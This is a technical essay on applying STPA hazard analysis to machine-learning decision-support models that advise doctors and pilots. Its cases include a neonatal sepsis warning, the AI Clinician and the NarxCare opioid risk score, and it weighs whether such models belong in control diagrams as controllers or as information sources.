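# Machine-learning decision support as an information source for human controllers

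## Control loops, process models and advisory models

Machine-learning decision support is software that has learned patterns from past cases and gives its output to a person, who decides what to do. For example, a doctor sees a risk score for a patient, or a flight crew sees a warning about the landing ahead. Because the software doesn't act on the patient or the aircraft directly, any harm it does comes through what a person believes. A hazard analysis of such software therefore needs a way to represent those beliefs. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), provides one in her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). STAMP describes a hospital, a cockpit or a chemical plant as a set of control loops.

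### The control loop

A driver and a car kept at a steady speed form a complete control loop. In the terms of Leveson and Thomas's handbook (2018), the driver is the controller and the car's motion is the controlled process. Pressing the accelerator or the brake is a control action, and the speedometer provides feedback. The driver uses that feedback to form a belief about the car's speed. This belief is the process model, also called a mental model when the controller is human. The control algorithm is the rule the driver uses to choose an action based on that belief, such as easing off the accelerator when the car is above the speed limit.

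The driver responds to how fast they think the car is going, which may differ from its actual speed. If the speedometer reads low, even a careful driver with a good rule for adjusting speed will drive too fast.

Leveson and Thomas use the same driver to explain feedforward control. An experienced driver approaching a hill presses the accelerator before the car loses speed, because they expect the hill to slow it down, and then uses the speedometer to correct the guess. A process model therefore has to contain more than the current state. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) also includes how the state can change. He lists having such a model as one of four conditions for control, which he takes from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. The other three are a goal, a means of affecting the process, and a way to find out its state.

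### Accidents as inadequate control

Older safety methods mostly trace a chain of failures leading to a loss, then try to make each failure rarer or put a barrier in its way. STAMP treats component failure as one cause among several and focuses on the limits the system must stay within and what enforces them. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026), the newest statement of the theory, gives the example of a reactor whose pressure must never exceed a certain value. Losses occur when the parts of a system interact in ways that violate such constraints. Often the controller's process model does not match the process, because it was wrong from the start or because feedback was incorrect, missing or late.

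The standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, which needed its descent engines until it touched the ground. Sensors in the legs were supposed to report touchdown, but unfolding the legs also shook the sensors, and the software treated the resulting signal as a landing. It shut the engines down about 40 metres up, and the lander hit the surface at around 50 miles an hour. The sensors, the software and the legs had all done what their specifications required, so looking for a broken part would not explain the crash.

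People can also make unsafe decisions because their beliefs about the process are wrong. In 2014 a reactor at the Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, exploded during a restart after maintenance. The operators had increased the heat when it was already too high. Leveson reconstructs what they believed at the time, and given those beliefs, adding heat was sensible. They thought the reactor was starting up too slowly, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. They expected alarms and pressure swings during a start-up and took them for normal. The reactor also had too few temperature sensors to reveal its hot spots. Everyone, including the designers, believed that the liquid used to warm the reactor could not react with the catalyst inside it.

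The theory's own author made this reconstruction after the accident, using someone else's report. It shows that STAMP can describe the accident well, but it is harder to know whether an analyst would have found the same scenario beforehand.

### The four steps of STPA

Analysts can find such scenarios beforehand with STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the hazard analysis that Leveson built on STAMP. They first name the losses that matter, such as a death or a destroyed aircraft, and the hazards that could produce them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system, such as "aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground", that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Leveson and Thomas warn beginners not to confuse hazards with their possible causes, such as "brake failure".

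The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Control actions point down and feedback points up, so height on the page represents authority. Arrows can also show information that is neither command nor feedback. The diagram shows only which channels exist, not whether anyone obeys the commands or whether feedback is timely and accurate.

The third step goes through the control actions one by one and asks when each would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas work through the automatic brake of an airliner, which yields an example of every type:

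- **Withheld:** the system does not brake during the landing roll, although the crew has armed it.
- **Given:** the system brakes during a normal take-off.
- **Mistimed:** the system brakes too long after touchdown.
- **Of the wrong duration:** the system stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

Leveson and Thomas claim that these four types are provably complete. Giving the right command in the wrong amount counts as a form of the second type. Whether any of them is unsafe depends on the context, since braking is right on one runway and disastrous on another. An unsafe control action stays on the list even when a safeguard might catch it, because STPA is a worst-case method and the safeguard may fail. An analyst studying decision support therefore may not rule out a bad outcome just because a competent person will be looking at the screen.

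The fourth step asks how each unsafe control action could come about, and how a safe one could fail to have its effect. The answers are loss scenarios. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, sorts them into four classes according to where in the loop the trouble lies. For the lander, with "the computer shuts down the engines while the spacecraft is in the air" as the unsafe action, they come out like this:

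- **Unsafe controller behaviour:** the touchdown signal correctly shows that the lander is in the air, and the computer shuts the engines down anyway.
- **Feedback path:** the lander is in the air, and the signal does not show it. This is the scenario that destroyed the real spacecraft.
- **Control path:** the computer sends no shutdown command, yet the lander receives one, perhaps from another controller.
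- **Controlled process:** no command arrives, and the engines stop all the same.

Thomas insists on looking for causes in every class, both with and without a failure. The lander's sensor signaled touchdown when vibration exceeded a threshold, as its designers had specified, so it had not failed. A trained model can be wrong in the same way, with all its code running as intended.

Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that in every comparison, STPA had found all the causes that traditional methods found, and many more. Thomas also reports that in eight years of trials, his scenario classes revealed overlooked causes every time. Both claims come from the methods' own developers. Leveson is more guarded in her 2026 paper about comparisons with the hazard and operability study, a team review of possible deviations from the intended design that is the usual alternative in the process industry. She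 writes that very few scientific comparisons exist, that many compare experienced users of the older method with STPA novices, and that the test cases are often very simple. The control loop is useful for showing where to look for causes, whether or not STPA outperforms other methods.

### People as controllers

A human controller can take the computer's place in the control loop, with some changes. People do not run fixed algorithms, so *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) replaces the control algorithm with a decision-making process. Leveson and Thomas also expand the controller's beliefs into separate mental models of the controlled process, the automation, the environment and any other controllers.

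For a person who receives advice about a process, the most important beliefs are about the state of the process (the car is doing 60), its behaviour (it will slow on the hill) and its environment (the road is wet). A driver can crash because one of these beliefs is wrong, even if the other two are right.

All of these models need updating, and displays are only one source of information. Leveson and Thomas write that a pilot also learns from air traffic control, the airline's operations centre, the feel of the controls, and looking out of the window and seeing a tornado. Training shapes how the pilot interprets this information. A less obvious source is the pilot's own commands, because people tend to assume that what they ordered has happened. A pilot who commands a change may therefore assume the aircraft has responded, even though the automation has blocked the command.

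In his slides on scenarios, Thomas treats this updating almost as a control action, with the same four ways of going wrong. A belief may fail to change when it should, change because of a misleading input, or change too late, or the controller may stop updating it too soon. He also asks what a controller assumes when two inputs conflict or an expected input is missing, and both questions become pressing when one of the inputs comes from an advisory model.

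Several researchers at MIT have thought the basic method analyzes the controller in too little detail. *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016) extends this analysis into a sequence of questions: whether the information is available, whether the controller detects it, how it changes the process model, how the control algorithm responds to that change, and whether the intended action is carried out. The order helps because "the operator had the wrong picture" can mean that the fact was never on the screen or that it was there and the operator didn't notice it, and these problems have different remedies.

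A year later Megan France, in *Engineering for humans* (2017), argued that STPA made analysts consider the conditions behind human error but gave little guidance on why people behave as they do. Her extension, STPA-Engineering for Humans, is a method for finding why an unsafe action can seem appropriate to the person taking it. She used it to compare four versions of an automated parking system with different levels of automation and to show how each would affect the driver's role in safety. Because she compared designs on paper, her results cannot show how often real drivers make these mistakes.

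*Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017) applies the same extension to the pilots' control of pitch in the loss of Air France flight 447. According to Leveson and Thomas, ice on a pressure probe left the autopilot unable to determine the aircraft's speed, and it switched itself off. The flight control system kept working but switched to a mode without stall protection. Pilots in that position need correct beliefs about both what the aircraft is doing and what the automation has stopped doing.

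Leveson and Thomas say their list of human factors is far from exhaustive and recommend bringing in a specialist. The list does include overreliance on automation, which is related to what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves.

### What an advisory model is

An advisory model is a machine-learning model whose output goes to a human decision-maker rather than directly to the process. For example, a model in a hospital ward might use each patient's pulse, temperature and blood tests to estimate the chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor is the controller, the patient's treatment is the controlled process, and ordering antibiotics is a control action. The model's score is another input that may change what the doctor believes.

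Aviation had advisory systems long before machine learning. In Thomas's introductory slides, an airliner's autopilot and flight director system sends pitch and roll commands to the control surfaces and guidance to the crew. The guidance is advice when it goes to a pilot who is flying by hand, while the commands act on the aircraft directly. This difference depends on where the output goes, so it would remain if a trained model replaced the system's rules. For example, a hypothetical model trained on recorded landings could warn the crew, some miles out, that the aircraft is likely to reach the runway too fast. The role such a model should have in the control structure depends on how much influence it has in practice, which is a separate question.

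We distinguish four kinds of advisory model output because each enters the human's control loop at a different place. The examples in the table are invented.

| Output | On the ward | In the cockpit | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the present state | This patient probably has sepsis now | The runway ahead is probably occupied | Belief about the state of the process |
| Forecast | This patient will probably need intensive care within twelve hours | The aircraft will probably reach the runway too fast | Belief about how the process will behave |
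| Ranking | Patients in the order in which to see them | Alternative airports, most suitable first | What the human considers first |
| Recommended action | Give antibiotics | Abandon the landing and go around | The decision itself |

A doctor can, at least in principle, check an estimate against other feedback by examining the patient or waiting for laboratory results. A forecast is harder to check when it is used, because the patient may look well then whether the forecast is right or wrong. Forecasts also encourage feedforward control, in which the doctor acts before the patient's condition changes, as a driver presses the accelerator before reaching a hill.

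A ranking gives the order of patients but not the size of the differences between them. The patient at the top of the list may be healthy on a day when no one is seriously ill, and the patient in ninth place may be gravely ill on a day when many are. For patients at the bottom, the likely unsafe control actions are treating them too late and not treating them at all.

A recommended action already includes a trade-off. For example, a person or a training procedure has set how many needless courses of antibiotics are acceptable to avoid one missed infection. The doctor can follow the advice without forming any new belief about the patient, and so has little basis for judging the next piece of advice if it seems odd.

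The
 category of a model's output can change with how it is used. A forecast becomes an alarm when a hospital adds a threshold. If the hospital then requires antibiotics within an hour of every alarm, the doctor is in practice receiving a recommended action, even though the model has not changed. An analyst therefore has to classify what reaches the human, together with the instructions that come with it, because the model's technical description is not enough to determine the category.

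## Where the advisory model is drawn in the control structure

After classifying what reaches the human, the analyst has to place the model in the diagram. This choice matters because the third step of STPA covers only control actions. If the analyst draws the model as a controller, they ask in that step when each of its outputs would be unsafe. If they draw it as a source of information, they consider its outputs in the fourth step, as possible reasons why the human did something unsafe. Most faults can be found with either drawing, but some are much easier to overlook in one than in the other.

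### The possible roles

An advisory model can sit on the feedback path between the patient and the doctor, as a thermometer does. Like a thermometer, it has no authority over the doctor. But a thermometer measures only one thing, and a doctor knows roughly how it can be wrong. The model combines many measurements with patterns from past patients, so two patients with the same score may have little in common.

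The analyst can also draw the model as an automated controller, with "raise an alert" or "give a diagnosis" as its control action. The model then controls the doctor, or at least the doctor's attention, and the diagram puts it above the person it advises. This odd-looking arrangement follows from a broad idea of what a controller is. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) count any component that enforces a safety constraint, technical or not, and they include monitoring and alerting. They suggest that if pilots are unreliable at checking distances, the analyst might add an automated warning system as another controller.

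A recommended action, such as "give half a litre of fluid", enters the loop later and goes directly into the doctor's control algorithm. It does not describe the patient, so it has no obvious place in the doctor's process model. *The Deeper Causes Behind Alert Fatigue* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes clinical decision support partly as software that provides treatment recommendations for clinicians to approve. The doctor who approves an order still issues the control action, so the diagram shows a human in charge, but it does not show whether the doctor formed any view of the patient first.

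A control structure can show the model as something its developers control. Crombie and Byrne (2023), in *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*, analysed software at the Aerospace Corporation that reads managers' weekly reports and flags possible risks for a person to review. One of their thirteen control structures has the model developer as the controller and the tuning of the model as the controlled process. The developer sets the tuning criteria, receives training results, and compares the false positive rate with the required rate. An analyst can use a diagram like this alongside any drawing of the model in use, and would consult it to find out why a model gives so many false alarms.

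### Questions that decide the role

A model whose output takes effect when the human does nothing is a controller, whatever its maker calls it. For example, if a model displays a recommended insulin dose on a screen and the nurse ignores it, no insulin flows. But if a pump delivers the dose after five minutes unless someone cancels it, the model controls the pump and the nurse has become a supervisor who can step in, even though the screen might look the same.

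For a model that cannot act alone, the analyst asks whether the output describes a state or recommends an action. "Sepsis is likely" is an input to the doctor's process model, and "give antibiotics" is an input to the control algorithm. Many real messages would do both, as in "sepsis is likely, consider antibiotics". These need two arrows, because a doctor can accept the diagnosis and still reject the drug, or give the drug as a precaution without believing the diagnosis.

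The analyst also has to ask whether the output limits what the human sees or may choose. A model that sorts a list of patients leaves everyone on it, but a model that hides patients below a certain risk keeps the doctor from disagreeing with its assessment of them. An ordering system that offers only the drugs a model has selected limits the doctor's choice. In the last two cases, the model is better drawn as a controller, even though a person still takes the final action.

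*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) uses a similar test in PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), its version of STPA for systems with machine-learning parts. In PHASE diagrams, an arrow is a control action if it constrains the behaviour of whatever receives it. Information that passes between collaborators without constraining either is drawn sideways, as an input or output. The constraint may come from the hospital's rules rather than the software, as when the doctor is required to give antibiotics after every alarm.

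### A ward alert drawn both ways

Suppose a model on a hospital ward reads every patient's vital signs and blood results each hour and estimates the risk that the patient will deteriorate within twelve hours. If the risk is above a set threshold, the model sends a message to the doctor's phone and does nothing else. The doctor may ignore the message and can still see all the patients and their charts. The alert is a forecast, and by the questions above it is a source of information.

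In that drawing, the doctor is the only controller of the patient's treatment. One of the doctor's control actions is transferring a patient to intensive care. It is unsafe for the doctor not to transfer a deteriorating patient, to transfer that patient too late, or to give the last bed to someone who does not need it. Duration does not apply, since a transfer happens once.

In step 4 the analyst asks why a competent doctor would leave a deteriorating patient on the ward. Perhaps the latest blood pressure reading was four hours old, so the estimated risk stayed low and no alert came. Perhaps the alert went to a doctor whose shift had ended. The alert may have arrived on time, but the doctor took it for a false alarm because the last six had been false. Or the doctor had meant to check on the patient but took the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient was well. The cause may also have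 been unrelated to the model. For example, a nurse may have thought the patient looked grey but been unable to reach anyone.

If the analyst draws the model as a controller, it gets its own rows in step 3. The model might raise no alert while a patient deteriorates, or raise one for a stable patient and draw the doctor away from a sicker one. It might raise the alert too late for treatment to help. Wrong duration, the last of STPA's four types, now applies too, because the alert could disappear from the phone before the doctor reads it, a problem that an analyst using the first drawing could easily have missed.

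In Step 4, the analyst then examines the model. An alert might fail to appear because of the old blood pressure reading, because someone set the threshold too high, because the training data contained few patients of this kind, or because the phone network dropped the message. With the information-source drawing, the analyst might have stopped at "the score was too low", which gives the model's developers very little to work on.

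Drawing the advisory model as a controller makes the doctor the controlled process. This is awkward for one of the four classes of loss scenario, in which a command arrives properly but the controlled process does not respond. The scenario becomes "the alert arrives and the doctor does nothing", which has to cover the six false alarms, the doctor's other patients and whatever the doctor found at the bedside. It also makes the doctor appear to be at fault, when ignoring the alert may have been the right decision.

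False alarms are also hard to analyze in Step 3, which judges a control action in its context. A single alert for a stable patient does little harm if it takes two minutes of the doctor's time. The thousandth alert may be identical, but by then the doctor believes alerts are worth less, and the harm comes later, when the doctor doesn't respond to a correct one. The analyst can write "raises too many alerts" as an unsafe control action, but needs the doctor's process model to explain why it is unsafe.

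| What goes wrong | Model as information source | Model as controller |
|---|---|---|
| An old blood pressure keeps the risk low, and no alert comes | Step 4, as a reason why the doctor does not transfer the patient | Step 3, as a missing alert, with the old reading as its cause in step 4 |
| The message vanishes before the doctor reads it | Step 4, if the analyst thinks of it | Step 3, as an alert that stops too soon |
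| The doctor takes a correct alert for a false alarm | Step 4, as a wrong belief about the alert | No unsafe alert to list; only "the doctor does not respond" |
| The doctor takes silence as good news | Step 4, as a belief formed from a missing input | Step 3 lists the missing alert, but not what the doctor made of it |
| A nurse's worry does not reach the doctor | Step 4, as missing feedback | Outside the model's rows altogether |

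An analyst who draws the model as a controller can keep the doctor's rows, and with them most of the entries in the middle column, and can therefore still find these scenarios. But a team with limited time has to spend some of it on the model's rows, which are concrete and lead to requirements that engineers can test. Requirements for the doctor's beliefs are harder to write, so I expect those beliefs to get less attention.

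### The neonatal sepsis warning

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon had to choose where to draw a real model in the control structure. The model, from a hospital in the Netherlands, estimates the likelihood of late-onset sepsis in very premature babies before a doctor suspects it. This kind of sepsis begins after the first week of life, from bacteria in the baby's surroundings. Its signs resemble those of other conditions, and a blood culture detects it only once it is well advanced. Doctors therefore often prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, which has side effects. An earlier warning could help with both the late detection and this use of antibiotics.

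The model was running in "shadow mode", meaning it ran for research while clinicians made their diagnoses without it. The analysis of its clinical use is based on simulated use.

Rismani and colleagues divided the case into data collection, model development and clinical use, following PHASE's advice to draw boundaries around the processes of building and using a model. In the first two parts, which resemble Crombie and Byrne's tuning loop, people control data or models. One hazard they found there is that the training data might contain features that exist only because a physician already suspected sepsis. The model's later advice could then partly repeat what doctors already suspected.

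For clinical use, they list five losses: death or injury, and loss of time, reputation, privacy and quality. They name three hazards: the physician misunderstands the output, wrongly diagnoses sepsis and prescribes antibiotics, or diagnoses sepsis too late. By the handbook's standard, the misunderstanding looks more like a cause of the other two than a hazard, but listing it as one includes the physician's beliefs in the analysis from the first step.

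The control diagram includes a physician, a medical laboratory, a patient and the early warning system. Rismani and colleagues left out the nurses and parents to keep it simple. This omission matters in a neonatal ward, where a nurse at the cot may notice a change and report it to the physician independently of the model.

The diagram has two versions, with the same model and output in both. In the first, physicians may decide whether to use the warning system, so the physician is at the top and the alarm comes in as feedback. The physician's two control actions are to order a blood culture and to diagnose and prescribe. In the second, physicians must use the system, so it moves above them and the alarm becomes a third control action.

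Their twelve unsafe control actions cover all three relationships:

| Control action | How it becomes unsafe |
|---|---|
| The physician orders a blood culture | Fails to order a needed test, orders one unnecessarily, orders it late, or orders it too early |
| The physician diagnoses and prescribes | Fails to diagnose or treat sepsis, acts on a misinterpretation, acts prematurely, or delays |
| The system raises an alarm of high risk | Raises no alarm when the risk is high, raises a false alarm, raises it late, or raises too many |

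The last row applies only to the diagram in which physicians must use the system. If use is optional, analysts have to identify those alarm faults in step 4, as reasons why the physician acted unsafely. Rismani and colleagues did not publish a separate list for each diagram, so their results cannot show whether any faults would have been missed this way.

The analysis describes five groups of loss scenarios. In the first, sepsis goes undetected because the alarm is missing or late and the physician misjudges the infant's condition. In another, the infant receives needless tests and treatment because the algorithm overestimates the risk or the physician misreads the output. In a third group, treatment may come late because the physician assumes that no alerts means low risk, or because the thresholds for acting are unclear. In a fourth, frequent false alarms can lead clinicians to ignore the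 alerts or switch them off, and so miss the true ones. The remaining group covers alerts that give no usable guidance or fit badly into the way the ward works.

Rismani and colleagues counted the alarm as a control action in step 3, but by this stage they call the link from the warning system to the physician a feedback loop. I think the slip is revealing because nearly all their explanations of why something goes wrong involve what the physician believes about the infant or the system, and in those explanations the alarm functions as information.

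Their rule for choosing a diagram also needs to be more precise. They write in one place that an assistant becomes a controller when users must follow its outputs, and in another that it does so when its use is mandatory. A physician who must read every alarm but may then disregard it is using the system only as a source of information. If the physician must order a blood culture after every alarm, the alarm is in effect an instruction, and only this kind of obligation clearly justifies drawing the system above the physician.

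PHASE makes analysts ask about the obligation, which an accuracy test would not. Rismani and colleagues point out that an audit of the alert model alone could find acceptable performance even if a clinician overtrusts or misreads an imperfect alert. Their diagram also lets an analyst trace a misdiagnosis to a gap in the data, a badly trained model, or a clinician who did not understand the alert. PHASE adds one class of loss scenario that they regard as specific to AI, in which existing safeguards do not keep up with retraining, updates or wider use.

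The evidence behind the case is thin. The lead author did the analysis using published articles and conversations with two people who helped build the model, then checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. The clinicians were not using the alarm, so nobody could compare the scenarios with what happens on the ward. Rismani and colleagues warn that the result depends on the analyst's assumptions, and recommend that several people do the analysis and compare their lists.

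### The AI Clinician and recommended treatment

An older system, the AI Clinician, outputs an action. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, for intensive care patients with sepsis. Its developers used reinforcement learning to train it on records of past treatment, from which it learned which choices led to the highest expected reward. The reward was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and negative if the patient had died.

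Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, examined its safety with a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems). They did not use STPA, but the four hazardous scenarios they defined have almost exactly the form of unsafe control actions, each with a dose and a context:

- giving no vasopressors and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure
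- giving the maximum dose of vasopressors to a patient with high blood pressure
- giving no fluids to a patient with low blood pressure and low central venous pressure, a rough sign of too little fluid in the circulation
- giving the maximum dose of fluids to a patient with normal blood pressure who has already accumulated more than ten litres and has high central venous pressure

The AI Clinician's recommendations and the doctors' treatments are both doses, so Festor and colleagues could judge them by the same list of four unsafe choices. In 984,269 decision points from an intensive care database, the doctors made one of these choices 21,489 times, or about 2.2 per cent. The original AI Clinician recommended one 20,079 times. It did better than the doctors in three of the four scenarios, and there was no statistically significant difference in the fourth, which involved low central venous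 pressure.

The researchers then retrained the program with a reward that subtracted 30 points for each unsafe choice, a figure they found by trial and error. The new version made 18,929 unsafe recommendations, 12 per cent fewer than the doctors' total. Its estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90 on the scale of the reward, compared with about 0 for the doctors. The researchers expected some fall because the new reward added penalties.

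In STPA terms, this comparison tests the program as if it were the controller, because it counts every recommendation as a dose given. No doctor received the advice, so the figures do not measure how often a doctor would have stopped an unsafe recommendation or rejected a safe one. Festor and colleagues call the AI Clinician a proof of concept and say they did not intend it for use as it stood.

The doctors' "unsafe" choices included giving little or no treatment for low blood pressure, which they did more than half the time. Patients treated this way tended to be less ill in other ways, and the researchers suggest that the doctors may have decided to tolerate the low pressure. Other patients, such as those with brain injuries, may need a higher blood pressure than usual. In such cases the right dose depends on something the doctor knows about the patient that may be missing from the data.

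A recommended dose can bypass the doctor's process model. This matters because a doctor who reads "blood pressure dangerously high" can object that it is meant to be high, while one who reads only "reduce the vasopressor" has to reconstruct the reason before noticing that it does not apply. The analyst should therefore draw the recommendation as an arrow into the doctor's control algorithm, and ask in step 4 whether the doctor would still have formed a belief about the patient before accepting it. If a pump took the dose directly from the program, the AI Clinician would be a controller, and the analyst could enter Festor and colleagues' four scenarios directly in its rows in step 3.

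### Choosing a drawing

Two prominent clinical analyses draw the adviser as a controller. *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists the rule-based decision support of the US Department of Veterans Affairs among the controllers, with "generate an alert" as its action. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) does the same for a system that provides a diagnosis. Leveson and Thomas are both on the Veterans Affairs team, so inexperience is unlikely to explain why the team drew the decision support as a controller.

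This drawing has several advantages. The analyst asks the same four questions about the adviser as about the human controllers, and so does not have to remember that an alert can come late or disappear. The answers become testable requirements, such as a limit on how old a blood pressure reading may be. The drawing also suits an organisation that added the alert specifically to keep patients safe, which is the point of Hong and colleagues' definition.

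That definition uses "enforce" loosely, though, because an alert keeps a patient safe only if somebody acts on it. Hong and colleagues found the same problem in their example, an app that recommends walking trails. They had added a monitoring dashboard as a safeguard, but it relied on an operator whose attention they had not yet analysed. Their analysis then found nothing to ensure that the operator would check the dashboard regularly, or keep checking it once tired of its notifications.

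The information-source drawing starts with the doctor, who can ignore the alert, so it places authority where it lies on the ward. It also shows the nurse, the bedside examination and the laboratory as other sources of belief. Its weakness is that it can reduce the model to a single arrow labelled "score". The Veterans Affairs analysis partly avoids choosing between the benefits of the different drawings, because it also traces some unsafe actions by clinicians to faults in the alerts they received.

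None of these works includes a controlled comparison of the two drawings. In such a test, similar teams would analyze the same system, each using one of the drawings, and researchers would check the teams' scenarios against incidents that later occurred. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 studies, mostly of vehicles, ships and robots. It sorted them by features such as the object under study and the changes made to the method, but not by the role given to an adviser.

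Comparing the totals in published analyses would not settle the question either, because the teams studied different systems, drew different boundaries, and divided their scenarios at different levels of detail. Rismani and colleagues found twelve unsafe control actions and five groups of loss scenarios, and Hagiwara and colleagues found twelve and 22. Crombie and Byrne list 69 scenarios that lead to unsafe control actions and another 86 that do not.

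Without such a test, the argument for drawing the model as an information source rests on how advice causes harm. If the human can ignore the output, sees everything they saw before and can still choose freely, then a wrong score can harm a patient only through what the human believes or decides, and the analysis should follow that path. The analyst can make up for the drawing's main weakness by borrowing from step 3. For each output that could explain an unsafe action, they ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong, late or removed too soon, then look for the cause inside the model and in the developers' loop.

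The drawing has to be updated if the model's role changes. For example, the ward might later connect its alert to the emergency team's pagers, so that the team comes whether or not the doctor has read the message. The model would then have a control action and need its own rows in step 3.

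## What the model's output tells the human

After drawing the advisory model as a source of information, an analyst has to establish what information it gives. A doctor who reads 39.5 degrees on a thermometer knows what the instrument measures, roughly how far off it can be, how old the reading is and over what range it works. The analyst needs to know the same four things about a model's score, though they can be much harder to find out.

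NarxCare, a US risk score for opioid painkillers, is a useful test case because many clinicians see it and its maker, Bamboo Health, has published a good deal about it. US states keep databases, called prescription drug monitoring programs, of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense to each patient. NarxCare turns these records into scores for doctors and pharmacists. According to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*, more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy chains use it.

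### Reading the score as a sensor

Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) describes two kinds of score. Three Narx Scores, for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants, summarise how much of each drug a patient has received and from how many prescribers and pharmacies, compared with other patients in the state's database. The Overdose Risk Score runs from 000 to 999 and is calculated by logistic regression, a simple kind of machine learning that gives each input a weight. Its nine inputs all come from the state database, and the one with the most weight is the total opioid dose over the past year, converted into an equivalent amount of morphine.

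Strictly speaking, Bamboo Health's Overdose Risk Score measures prescription dispensing. The company trained it on more than 5,000 people whose autopsies showed an accidental overdose and on 500,000 patients of similar age and sex who had not died of one. The score shows how closely a patient's prescription record resembles the records of the people who died.

The score's users and its maker describe it differently. *Exploration of Overdose Risk Score and Postoperative Complications and Health Care Use*, a study of knee replacements, treats it as a measure of a patient's overall consumption of prescription drugs. The 2023 manual calls it an indicator of the likelihood of accidental overdose death. In its FAQ, Bamboo Health denies that the score predicts such a death "now or in the future". A doctor could reasonably interpret a score of 450 in any of these ways.

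The question of delay has two answers, because the data and the model age separately. A score computed this morning from last week's prescriptions still rests on weights fitted to deaths between 2013 and 2016. (Bamboo Health also offers some users a newer version with different inputs and weights, and reports that it performs better.)

A model's range is the kind of case it was trained on, which here is adults aged 18 to 85 in one Midwestern state, 94 per cent of them urban. The model returns an ordinary-looking number for any patient whose nine inputs are in the database, even one outside this range, whereas many instruments give an error or stick at the end of the scale when out of range.

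### Where the comparison breaks down

The opioid score is inferred rather than measured directly, and the same evidence can have different causes. Bamboo Health's manual includes an invented patient with a narcotic score of 671 who has seen 17 prescribers in a year. He may be collecting drugs from doctors who do not know about each other, or he may go to a clinic where the staff rotate. Another patient in the manual has only ever taken sedatives but has a narcotic score above zero. Bamboo Health adds this "awareness value" to remind doctors that the two kinds of drug are dangerous together.

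Medicines for opioid addiction also count towards the total dose, some of them heavily, so a patient's overdose score can rise when they start treatment for addiction.

Unlike the errors of a slightly inaccurate thermometer, a model's errors also fall unevenly across patients. A model tends to go wrong for patients who are least like those in its training data, or whose records don't mean what such records usually mean. *Dosing Discrimination*, a legal critique of these scores, argues from the choice of inputs that the scores are probably too high for women and racial minorities with complex pain conditions, for poor, uninsured and rural patients, and for people with several illnesses. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found no public analysis of how the Overdose Risk Score performs in different groups, so nobody outside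 the company could check this prediction.

This matters to the doctor because a model's average accuracy, even when measured honestly, is a poor guide to its accuracy for an unusual patient, and unusual patients are often the ones the doctor wants help with.

Acting on a forecast can change the outcome. Suppose a doctor refuses a prescription because of a high score, and the patient, still in pain, tries two other doctors. The number of prescribers is one of the score's inputs, so the next score is higher and appears to confirm the first. *FairSense* (2025) simulates this kind of loop, in which an insufficient prescription affects a patient's later visits and therefore the data behind later scores.

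The feedback loop can also make a correct warning look wrong. If the doctor responds to the warning by safely lowering the dose, the patient survives and the warning goes into the records as a false alarm. A developer who later compares scores with deaths, or retrains the model on those records, will conclude that such patients were never in much danger.

### An STPA of the opioid score

*System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2022) applied STPA to a notional score modelled on those in use. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller account. The team had five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert, and the first analysis took two weeks. Without access to a real scoring system or its data, they worked from state operating manuals, pharmacy workflows, legal requirements,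 training documents and research that had rebuilt similar models.

The study began with 30 losses, including untreated pain and patients driven to illegal drugs, and sorted them into five groups. It derived 11 hazards from these, such as under-prescribing and an inappropriately high score. Its control structure has seven main loops. The study analysed two of them, patient care and the developers' decisions about data, and found 13 unsafe control actions.

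Jatho and colleagues draw the scoring algorithm as a controller, with the score as its control action and the patient's data as its feedback. They also give the algorithm control actions over doctors. Authorities can track the average score of a doctor's patients, send a warning letter when a figure crosses a threshold, and in some states alert the police. The prospect of such a letter constrains a doctor, so the control actions over doctors are easy to defend. A single patient's score looks more like information, because the doctor may read it and then disregard it.

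This choice of drawing affects what the team found. In the patient care loop, the score is the only control action in their table, and it can be missing, given when it should not be, too low or too high. Prescribing and dispensing have no rows, so the table doesn't cover a doctor who misreads a correct score. The team also marked timing as not applicable, although an out-of-date prescription record can obviously make a score misleading.

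In their best-known finding, Jatho and colleagues conclude that the model's actual target is drug diversion, meaning the illegal distribution or abuse of prescription drugs, although states adopted these scores to reduce addiction and overdose deaths. Reducing diversion might save lives, but it might also cause deaths if patients who can't get a prescription buy something more dangerous on the street. They point out that diversion and opioid prescribing fell as the monitoring programs spread, while overdose deaths kept rising. That is compatible with their worry, though an increase in illegal drugs for unrelated reasons would produce the same pattern.

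The team had to infer the target. The manual that Bamboo Health released seven months later does not support that inference for the Overdose Risk Score, which was trained to predict death by accidental overdose. The Narx Scores rank patients by exposure and have no outcome as a target.

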